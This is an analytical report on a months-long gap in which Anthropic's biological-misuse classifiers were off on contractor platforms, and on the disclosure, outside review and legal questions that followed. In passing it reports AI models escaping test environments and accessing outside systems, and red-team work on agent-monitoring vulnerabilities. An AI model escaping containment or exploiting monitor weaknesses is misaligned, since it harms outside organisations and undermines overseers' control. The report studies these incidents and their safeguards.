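Anthropic wrote that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but it also decided that the risk in February had been higher than it thought. These two main conclusions are compatible if the first is about what these particular contractors did, which Anthropic judged partly from its review of their transcripts, and the second is about how confident the company should have been in February, when its safeguards had a gap it did not know about.

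The discovery also lowers confidence in safeguards that have nothing to do with contractors. Anthropic wrote that it now sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A company believes its safeguards work partly because it hasn't heard of them failing, but that is good evidence only if failures are usually detected, and this one went unnoticed for eleven months. As a rough illustration, a company that finds nine in ten of its faults has about one hidden fault for every nine it knows of, while a company that finds only half has as many hidden faults as known ones. Anthropic learned that it was probably finding a smaller share of its faults than it had assumed. This was as true in February as in August, so it made sense to correct the old rating.

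Mowshowitz thinks this deserved the most concern, and events soon supported his view. The three cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic found in July happened because an outside company had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic investigated only because OpenAI had disclosed that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment. This fault differed in kind from the gap, but Anthropic had again relied on an incorrect setting in a system on the periphery of its operations.

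The August Risk Report also raised the risk rating for misaligned AI (models that pursue harmful aims of their own) from very low to low. Most press coverage led with that change, according to The Next Web, but it had weaker grounds than the biological correction, which followed from a specific fault that Anthropic had found and measured. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low" for misaligned AI, and that it was allowing for uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz adds that having to correct one "very low" rating makes it harder to trust the argument for another.

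Mowshowitz finds "low" a reasonable rating for biological risk at present, though raising the rating by one step may seem a small response to a fault of this size. No outside reviewer has published a check of the corrected rating. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers only the misalignment chapter.

### The procedure for noncompliance

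Anthropic has an internal procedure for suspected breaches of the policy. The table lists its steps and what the company has made public about each in this case.

| Step | What the rules provide | What is known about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Staff can report possible noncompliance, anonymously if they wish | Nothing |
| Investigation | Anthropic investigates promptly and documents its findings | It reviewed the transcripts, but has not said whether it did so under this procedure |
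| Routine notice to the Board | Under version 2.2, minor cases could wait for a quarterly summary | Nothing |
| Prompt notice to the Board | Required if the report proves correct and the safety risk is material | Nothing |
| Public notice | Optional | Anthropic disclosed the gap in the August Risk Report |

If Anthropic regarded the gap as noncompliance, it should have told the Board promptly. It would be hard for the company to argue that the risk was not material, even though it found no clear misuse and considered harm very unlikely, because the fault led it to raise a rating for the whole company.

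The procedure starts only if somebody suspects a breach, and Anthropic had recently made suspicions easier to report. It revised its reporting rules in February 2026 and published them on 24 March. The new rules added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation, as an engineer who was unsure about the flag in April could have done.

The contractors were in a good position to notice that Claude's answers were not being blocked, but the rules were not written for them. Anthropic wrote the version it published in December 2025 for employees and Board members. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, examined that version and concluded that it also seemed to cover research partners and organizations that evaluate models. A data vendor's contractor does not fit any of these groups well, and would also have needed to know that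 the classifiers were supposed to be on.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust may have learned of the gap through the regular briefings that version 3.2 required. The gap would have been an obvious subject for one of the first briefings, but Anthropic has not said whether it discussed the gap there.

The good reasons for redacting some details of a failed safeguard do not apply to the date the Board learned of the failure. That date would not help an attacker, and it would show whether the procedure worked.

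### From April to August

Anthropic disclosed the gap 15 to 19 weeks after the classifiers began running on the contractor platforms, depending on which day in April they started. It published a good deal about its safeguards during that time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 April | Version 3.1 of the policy takes effect, and Anthropic updates its safety roadmap |
| April, day unknown | The classifiers begin running on the contractor platforms |
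| 29 April | Version 3.2 takes effect |
| 26 May | Version 3.3 takes effect |
| 8 July | Version 3.4 takes effect |
| 15 July | Cutoff date for the August Risk Report |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three incidents from its cybersecurity tests |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the Risk Report and discloses the gap |

The log entries for 2 April, 29 April and 26 May do not mention the gap, though the first may predate its discovery. In the 2 April entry, Anthropic announced that it had finished an internal study of how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards, so it was already looking for weaknesses that spring.

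A system card, the document Anthropic publishes with a new model, would have been another natural place to disclose the problem. Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is mentions an earlier disclosure in a system card or anywhere else. Mowshowitz, who had also read the Claude Mythos 5 card, describes almost everything in the August report as new.

The policy does not seem to have required Anthropic to disclose the gap sooner. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on an online forum, describes two rules that require the company to publish extra analysis. One applies when it releases a significantly more capable model. The other applies when it determines that a model it uses internally falls within the policy's scope, and gives it 30 days to publish. Both rules are triggered by new models, so a broken safeguard would not have required Anthropic to publish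 anything under them.

The post argues that Anthropic failed to publish such an analysis for Mythos when it was due. If so, the company also missed a good opportunity to correct the February report. The rule covers only the model, but it would have been strange to update the analysis of a stronger model's risks while leaving a known error about the safeguards uncorrected.

Anthropic also had a chance to improve the rule itself when it revised its approach to updates between Risk Reports in version 3.3, which took effect within two months of the gap's closing. As described in the log, that revision concerned "the risks of individual models". Anthropic could have added a duty to report serious safeguard failures within, say, 30 days, which would have been more useful to outsiders than most of the changes it made that spring.

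Some delay was reasonable. Anthropic had 133 million exchanges to search, and it may have wanted to look for similar faults before drawing attention to this one. Deciding how to correct the February rating would also have taken time.

But Anthropic reported the cybersecurity incidents faster. It began investigating in July and reported three incidents on 30 July, two weeks before the Risk Report. A month later it was still analyzing why Claude had behaved as it did. It could have handled the gap the same way, with a short notice in May and the full account in August. The cybersecurity cases were more urgent, though, because Claude had entered other organizations' systems and OpenAI had just disclosed a similar problem. The gap was not known to have harmed anyone outside Anthropic.

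According to The Next Web, Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same gaps. A single paragraph published in May would have been enough, because those developers did not need to know about Anthropic's transcripts or its revised rating.

### Repairs and later controls

The only repair Anthropic is known to have made to the platforms is the basic one of restoring the blocking classifiers, which have run there since April 2026. The Next Web, ai.rud.is and Mowshowitz do not report whether reviewers now receive the classifiers' flags, although it would be surprising if Anthropic had restored the blocking and left the flags unrecorded.

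It is also unclear whether the vendors now screen contractors more carefully. Anthropic's footnote about threat actors getting hired concerns the time before April 2026, possibly because screening improved that month. The date may instead refer only to the classifiers, which made such a job much less useful to an attacker.

Anthropic was making much larger changes to its security at the time. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work. Most had done so by early summer.

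Some of this work might have prevented the gap. Anthropic retired old infrastructure configurations and internal services that several groups shared, and the gap arose because contractors and employees were using the same infrastructure under the same flag. The work could also have led to the gap's discovery, since engineers were examining old settings in the month it was found. Anthropic does not connect the work to the gap. It attributes the effort to the arrival of Mythos, which well-resourced attackers might want to steal, and to the rapid growth of its infrastructure and its use of AI agents.

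Anthropic admitted in August that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside organizations. It had relied mostly on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. The contractor platforms had a similar weakness because they relied heavily on a single flag.

On 31 August Anthropic described further controls, which it had introduced because of the cybersecurity incidents. These included:

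- a classifier that detects in real time when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person
- more robust isolation for high-risk internal cybersecurity tests
- a set of practices for outside evaluators, who should verify the configuration of their test environment before every evaluation

The last of these is the most relevant to the gap, since a similar check of the contractor platforms would have exposed it. But Anthropic wrote the practices for cybersecurity evaluations. It said it planned to extend them beyond evaluations, and mentioned partners with access to Mythos 5 but not data vendors.

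Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than intended. Something similar went wrong on the platforms, where a setting lowered the protections without anyone deciding that it should. However, the new controls apply to agents that employees run, and the company described them as unfinished.

Wider monitoring would probably not have caught a contractor who was misusing Claude. Anthropic has expanded its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents, but the contractors were mostly having conversations. The monitoring also mainly targets misconduct by the model, such as deceiving a user or sabotaging a task, rather than people asking about pathogens. According to ai.rud.is, the August Risk Report gives a sampling rate of 0.02 percent for internal traffic outside the main categories, and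 even that sampling is inconsistent. At that rate, if someone asked 50 questions about a weapon, there would be about a 1 percent chance that any of them were sampled.

Two other changes improve Anthropic's biological safeguards but don't address this fault. The retrained biology classifier has no effect on a platform where it isn't running. The plan to keep customers' data for 30 days would not have helped either, because Anthropic already had the contractors' transcripts and did not search them for biological misuse until after the gap closed.

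A more direct safeguard would be to run Anthropic's regular test prompts from an ordinary contractor's account as well, and raise an alarm if Claude's reply is not blocked. It is unclear from what has been published whether the company has done this. Its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, would be the natural place to disclose it.

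## Who outside Anthropic has checked its account?

Apparently nobody outside Anthropic has checked its account. Every figure in the public account of the gap, from the 50,000 contractors to the 62 transcripts that staff read in full, comes from Anthropic. METR has reviewed two other parts of the August Risk Report, but not the part on biological weapons.

### Three routes to an outside review

Version 3.4 of the policy provides for outside review in three ways.

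| Route | What starts it | Is the result public? | Result for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory external review | A Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research, and its public version is significantly redacted | Yes | Not triggered |
| Review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The Trust asks for it | Public or private | No request by mid-August 2026, and none reported since |
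| Review of procedural compliance | Roughly every year | The policy does not say | No published review known |

The trigger for mandatory review doesn't involve biological weapons or safeguards, so a classifier failure alone can't oblige Anthropic to bring in a reviewer, however bad it is. This omission is odd because Anthropic already depends on its safeguards against known biological weapons, having judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold.

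Even so, the August report came fairly close to triggering a review. AI can cross the research threshold by doubling the pace of AI progress. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that this had not happened but that it was "less confident" than before. Anthropic was less certain still in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

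METR's opinion doesn't trigger the rule, which applies only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic also revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the report's cutoff date, to clarify that a large speedup from AI would not be enough to cross it if the overall pace of progress was constant or slowing.

The other condition is that the redactions keep a reader of the public version from judging whether Anthropic's conclusions are right. There was at least an argument that this condition was met. Anthropic had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 review its misalignment assessment, and The Next Web reported that one criticism in the review was that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment. But the decision belongs to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the CEO, the Board or the Trust.

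A mandatory review would have helped in examining the gap because it has to cover every section of the Risk Report. The reviewers would have seen an almost unredacted text and commented publicly, normally within 30 days. They would also have had to say whether the report contained enough information to assess the risk, so they could have asked how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 was likely to miss. But Anthropic promises such reviewers only the report and "some time" answering their questions, not access to its systems, so they would probably have tested the company's reasoning without seeing the 348 red-teaming transcripts that staff had not read.

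### The Trust and the yearly review

The Trust could have had the gap reviewed without any of these conditions. Since April 2026 it has had the power to request a review of a whole Risk Report or single sections, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewer. The Trust had not used this power when the August report came out. Mowshowitz wrote that in the Trust's place he would at least request a review next time.

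The Trust may have had reasons for holding back. The power was less than four months old, and METR's work on other sections may have seemed enough for one report. The Trust may also have asked for a private review since then, and outsiders might not know. Still, there was a strong case for reviewing the biological section, because Anthropic had found a serious fault in its own safeguards and had, on its own, investigated it and decided how far to correct its rating. A request limited to that section would have been a modest use of the power.

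The yearly compliance review is the least visible of the three. Anthropic does not promise to publish the findings, and neither The Next Web nor Mowshowitz mentions such a review in connection with the gap.

The review also might not cover much of the gap, since the policy limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could check whether the Risk Report appeared on time, whether it disclosed changes in safeguards and whether the Board received the notices it was due. But whether a classifier was running on a particular platform seems closer to an outcome. A careful reviewer might have asked how Anthropic knew that its safeguards were in place everywhere, but one who relied on the company's documents would have found the same mistaken description as everyone else.

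### What METR reviewed

METR's first review of the August report, by Jurkovic and colleagues, appeared on 20 October 2026 and covers the chapter on misaligned AI. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of the Risk Report, so they could not compare it with Anthropic's records.

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after the company's feedback but kept its conclusions. These terms were weaker than those of a mandatory review, in which reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like. When a company holds a veto, readers can't tell whether it has blocked other, less favorable reviews.

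METR has criticized Anthropic in public, though. Its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research. Together with the November finding on the research threshold, this makes it hard to argue that METR simply approves Anthropic's claims.

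METR's *Updates* page lists two reviews of the August report, neither about biology. It also shows that METR was testing Anthropic's controls while the gap was open. A staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published the results on 26 March 2026. The exercise did not cover contractors chatting with Claude, and the classifiers stayed off on their platforms until April.

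### What embedded evaluators could add

Anthropic has since given METR much deeper access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said METR would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members received company equipment and office space. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their analysis.

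*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Anthropic keeps the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Under a similar right in METR's November review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing information. This is better than a veto because readers can learn that something was withheld.

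Employee-like access is also better than a document review for finding this kind of fault, because the February Risk Report left out the contractor platforms. Evaluators with internal access could have tested those platforms, and they could still check Anthropic's review of the transcripts.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes much the same purpose for evaluators inside a company, who could verify that it keeps its safety commitments and "identify blind spots". Accenture, a consulting firm, will test safeguards as part of its work. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years, which gives Accenture a large stake in staying on good terms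 with Anthropic.

Anthropic also names SecureBio as an evaluator. SecureBio specializes in biological risk, so it would be a natural choice to examine the gap. Neither SecureBio nor Accenture is known to have published anything about the contractor platforms.

Some critics doubt that such arrangements can restrain Anthropic at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given them. He compares METR with financial auditors, who would have to step aside if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

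The policy's similar rule for formal external reviews excludes anyone with a financial interest in Anthropic, or with family, romantic or household ties to people there, but not friends of its staff. METR's published disagreements partly address the worry about its independence. But METR has no authority to make Anthropic fix anything, and it has access only as long as Anthropic allows it. Publishing a criticism might still be enough for a fault like the gap, because Anthropic hadn't noticed the classifiers were off and switched them on once it knew.

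Giving an outside evaluator broad access to Anthropic's internal tools also carries a risk, because Anthropic then has to rely on the evaluator's security, as it relied on its data vendors'. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an API key it used for public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### How commentators judged the disclosure

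The Next Web was the harshest on the gap itself, ranking it above both the higher misalignment rating and the unreleased Model 2. That seems right as a judgment about safeguards, because the gap was a failure that actually happened. A reader who cares most about where AI is heading could reasonably put Model 2 first.

Mowshowitz was more favorable. He had been skeptical of Risk Reports but wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was volunteering embarrassing information he had not expected to see. He worried about how long mistakes like the gap persist, but still called the document a "moderately positive update overall". He already expected a company like this to make errors at least as bad, so the news to him was mainly that Anthropic admitted them. His judgment depended on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst, which no outsider has been able to confirm for the biological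 section.

Some readers judged Anthropic's candor and its competence differently. Mowshowitz quotes Aaron Scher's comment on the misconfigured filters for training data, a failure that, like the gap, went unnoticed for a long time. Scher praised the company for releasing such information but thought its level of organizational competence would not survive superintelligence.

ai.rud.is was less generous about the corrected rating and called it a "quiet retroactive downgrade". "Quiet" is fair in the sense that the correction sits deep in a 186-page document and attracted less attention than the misalignment rating. But Anthropic did state the new rating and the reason for it, which a company trying to bury the matter would probably have avoided.

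There has been surprisingly little public argument about whether the gap broke the policy. Neither The Next Web nor Mowshowitz calls it a breach or defends Anthropic against that charge.

The closest thing to a debate is about the policy as a whole. In October, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed the rewritten policy among his complaints about Anthropic because version 3 dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, replied that the change was necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

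The gap partly supports each of them. It supports Calvin because finding the fault would have had a fixed consequence under the old version but had none under the new one. But it also shows the limits of a strict rule. The old version was in force for nine months of the gap and made no difference, because nobody knew about the fault.

Amodei also cited Anthropic's "very strong biological safeguards" as a costly step it had taken for safety. That fairly describes what customers have faced, but not the contractor platforms during the gap.

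### Have other developers disclosed anything similar?

The Next Web ended its article by claiming that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Whether this is true depends on how similar a disclosure has to be to count as comparable.

The claim is too strong if it covers any serious failure of a company's controls. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, and the failures there led to a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident was worse than the classifier gap in one respect, because it is known to have affected an outside organization.

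For biological safeguards, the closest case is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December. It describes tests of several versions of an OpenAI model, including one with its biological classifiers switched off. An early version without classifiers rarely refused requests about evading screening, presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The corrected model refused every such request, and OpenAI released it on 17 November. Versions with the full safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

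The main differences from Anthropic's gap are that OpenAI turned the classifiers off deliberately, for a test, and fixed the weakness before the public could use the model. The case is still relevant because, with Anthropic's classifiers off, contractors faced little besides Claude's own refusals, and SecureBio's result shows that a new version of a model can lose much of that protection without its developer intending it. Outside testers caught the problem in OpenAI's model within days because they tested its refusals separately from the classifiers.

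OpenAI has also let outsiders attack its internal monitoring. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They found several new vulnerabilities that an AI agent might exploit, but the results did not document a safeguard that had been off.

The Next Web's claim seems to hold in a narrower form. No other developer is known to have disclosed, by early December 2026, that a safeguard against biological misuse was missing for months from a system in use. This doesn't show that Anthropic's controls are worse than its rivals', because other companies may have the same fault and not have found or disclosed it. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's string of admissions made OpenAI's failures look less extraordinary, which suggests that such mistakes are common in the industry. No other developer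 is known to have published the result of checking its own platforms for such a gap.

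## Could the gap have broken a law?

The gap may have led Anthropic to break California's AI safety law, SB 53, but the case looks fairly weak. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have alleged that the gap broke any law. The most plausible claim concerns Anthropic's inaccurate description of its safeguards in February 2026, but SB 53 excuses honest, reasonable mistakes.

### What SB 53 requires

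SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so it covers only the last three to four months of the gap and, if traffic was steady, about 40 million of the 133 million exchanges. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anthropic accepts that it has to comply.

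The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, has three requirements that bear on the gap. A large developer must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, and follow it
- report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework

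Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. The statute doesn't specify whether a lapse that lasts for months counts as one violation or many.

SB 53 does not require classifiers or any other particular safeguard. It mostly requires a developer to follow its own framework, so running a model without classifiers is not a violation in itself.

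The statute defines catastrophic risk more broadly than Anthropic does in its own policy. The statute's definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way a model could contribute is by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic uses the term for far worse outcomes, such as existential threats.

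The law is also clearer than the policy about whether the contractor platforms were a deployment. Under SB 53, giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it. The contractors were producing training and test data, so their access was almost certainly not a deployment. Anthropic therefore did not have to publish the transparency report that the law requires before a deployment. The law still covered the platforms in part, because its definition of catastrophic risk also includes risk from a model's development and use.

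The framework also only has to cover models above the computing threshold. Computing power is an imperfect measure of ability, so an efficiently trained model could fall below the threshold and still be dangerous. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gap the law covers without knowing which models the contractors used and how much computing power went into each.

### Was the gap a critical safety incident?

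The gap does not seem to fit any of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | How the gap compares |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury | Contractors conversed with the models and did not have the weights |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | No known harm |
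| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | A setting turned off the classifiers, but no model escaped control |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, and thereby shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | The cause was a flag on the traffic, not deception by Claude |

Even if a contractor had obtained serious help with a weapon, the gap would not have counted as a critical safety incident until somebody was harmed. Legislators seem to have intended this. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill limited some kinds of incident "to those that actually result in harm".

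That choice spares companies from reporting every malfunction, but it means the state may not hear about a failed safeguard in time to prevent harm. If the gap had counted, Anthropic would have had to report it by mid-May 2026, assuming it discovered the problem in April. The public might still have learned nothing before August, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law.

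Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The statute does not define internal use, and work on the contractor platforms might qualify. But a company only has to summarize assessments it has made, and Anthropic did not consider these platforms in its February assessment. The summaries are confidential, so the gap may have appeared in a later one without outsiders knowing.

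### What Anthropic's compliance framework promises

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, becoming the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic said that this framework, not the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, would be its compliance document for SB 53 and other regulations. Breaching the policy therefore does not automatically break the law.

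Anthropic's summary of the framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, among other risks. It describes a tiered system for evaluating what models can do, an approach to reducing risks, and procedures for protecting model weights and responding to incidents. The summary does not mention classifiers or contractors, so it does not show that Anthropic promised to run biological classifiers on the human feedback platforms.

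Whether the gap broke the law depends largely on the framework's exact wording. If the framework requires certain safeguards whenever anyone outside the company uses a sufficiently dangerous model, the gap probably violated the framework from the day the law took effect. If it requires them only for deployed models, Anthropic could argue that the contractors' access was not a deployment. If it only describes a general approach, it would be hard to show that a fault on one set of platforms violated it.

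SB 53 also requires a framework to describe the internal governance that ensures the company carries out its plans. The absence of a safeguard for eleven months is evidence that this governance worked badly. But a company can follow its stated procedures and still miss a fault, so the length of the gap does not prove a violation.

The voluntary policy might be enforceable too. The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that definition quite well. California could argue that a company with two such documents can't choose which one is binding. This would matter most for the first eight weeks of 2026, when version 2.2 of the policy, which had firmer conditions, was still in force.

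The argument is probably too ambitious. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and follow one framework, and Anthropic said in advance which document that was. Making every voluntary safety promise enforceable would also give companies a reason to promise less. Still, Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that companies' existing commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", and that benefit is smaller if the commitments remain in a document the law does not cover.

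### Was the February Risk Report misleading?

California has a better argument based on the February 2026 Risk Report. State law bans any materially false or misleading statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk from its frontier models, regardless of what the developer promised in its compliance framework. Anthropic published the report while the law was in force, and the report's list of groups that could use its models without classifiers left out the contractors.

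The omission was probably material. It hid the largest group of people without classifiers, and Anthropic raised its risk rating for February after discovering the gap.

Anthropic's defense would be that SB 53 exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". There is no sign that the company knew about the gap in February, so good faith seems likely. The exemption requires both conditions, though, and whether the statement was reasonable is more open to dispute.

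It helps Anthropic that the faulty setting had also turned off the records that might have warned the people writing the report, but one test question from a contractor's account would have exposed the problem. I think Anthropic would probably win this argument, because the law was two months old and there was no established standard for how thoroughly a developer should check such a statement. A second company that made the same mistake after Anthropic's disclosure would have a weaker excuse.

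Anthropic would also have a weaker excuse for any inaccurate statement it made after finding the gap. If it had repeated in June that the classifiers had covered everyone except the listed groups, it could hardly have claimed good faith, but nobody appears to have identified such a statement. Leaving the February report uncorrected until August is less clearly a violation, because the law bans making misleading statements but does not expressly require a company to correct old ones.

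Anthropic's May 2025 statements about its classifiers raise no issue under SB 53, because they came before the law took effect.

### Enforcement in California

Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties for these violations. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for having no systematic way to verify that companies follow their frameworks. It predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The gap supports this criticism, since the classifiers stayed off for more than three months under the new law, and the public learned of this from Anthropic.

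Whistleblowers would have been of limited help, because the protections SB 53 added cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A vendor's contractor who notices that Claude's answers aren't blocked is excluded. The state also has few options when a company has been careless but broken no law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in without a violation.

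California Attorney General Rob Bonta has acted mainly against OpenAI. In August 2026, his office opened a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the office added that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Bonta said his office was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta*.

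California sued OpenAI in mid-November. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The state also accuses the company of being a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

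The suit shows that California is willing to sue over safeguards missing during development, not only those missing from a product. But a similar case over Anthropic's gap would be harder to bring, because the state would struggle to show that Anthropic acted knowingly and the gap has no known victim comparable to Hugging Face.

Congress has also paid more attention to cybersecurity. On 2 September, less than three weeks after Anthropic disclosed the gap, Representative Greg Casar (2026) sent the company a critical letter about its models' unauthorized access to outside systems. He complained that it had not fully answered his earlier questions, including how it decides when to report an incident to its leadership and the government. That question would also be useful to ask about the gap, which his letter does not mention.

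New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Neither state appears to have taken action over the gap.

### The EU's code of practice

European law covers more of the gap than SB 53 does, but a penalty is unlikely. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including risks from a model's development. Anthropic signed the general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, which is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties.

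| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties began to apply to newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4 |

The duties therefore applied to Anthropic's newer models for most of the gap, but the gap closed at least three months before the Commission gained the power to fine anyone. The Commission therefore probably could not fine Anthropic for it. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would be far more than California's penalty.

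The code's requirements may fit the gap better than SB 53's do. Companies that sign the code commit to appropriate safety measures throughout a model's life, so they could not easily exclude contractors from those measures merely because the contractors were helping to develop the models. They must also write and implement a safety framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the code, has placeholder sections for a developer to complete. As in California, much would depend on what the developer wrote in its framework.

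Anthropic seems to use the same compliance framework for both. By July 2026, the company was saying that the framework also covered harmful manipulation, which is one of the code's four main risks but was not in its December summary.

The code also requires companies to report serious incidents. The AI Act defines these by their consequences, such as a death or serious damage to health or property, so a missing safeguard with no known harm would probably not qualify.

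### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. It used its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. A subpoena demands evidence without accusing the recipient of wrongdoing. No known report connects the inquiry to the contractor platforms.
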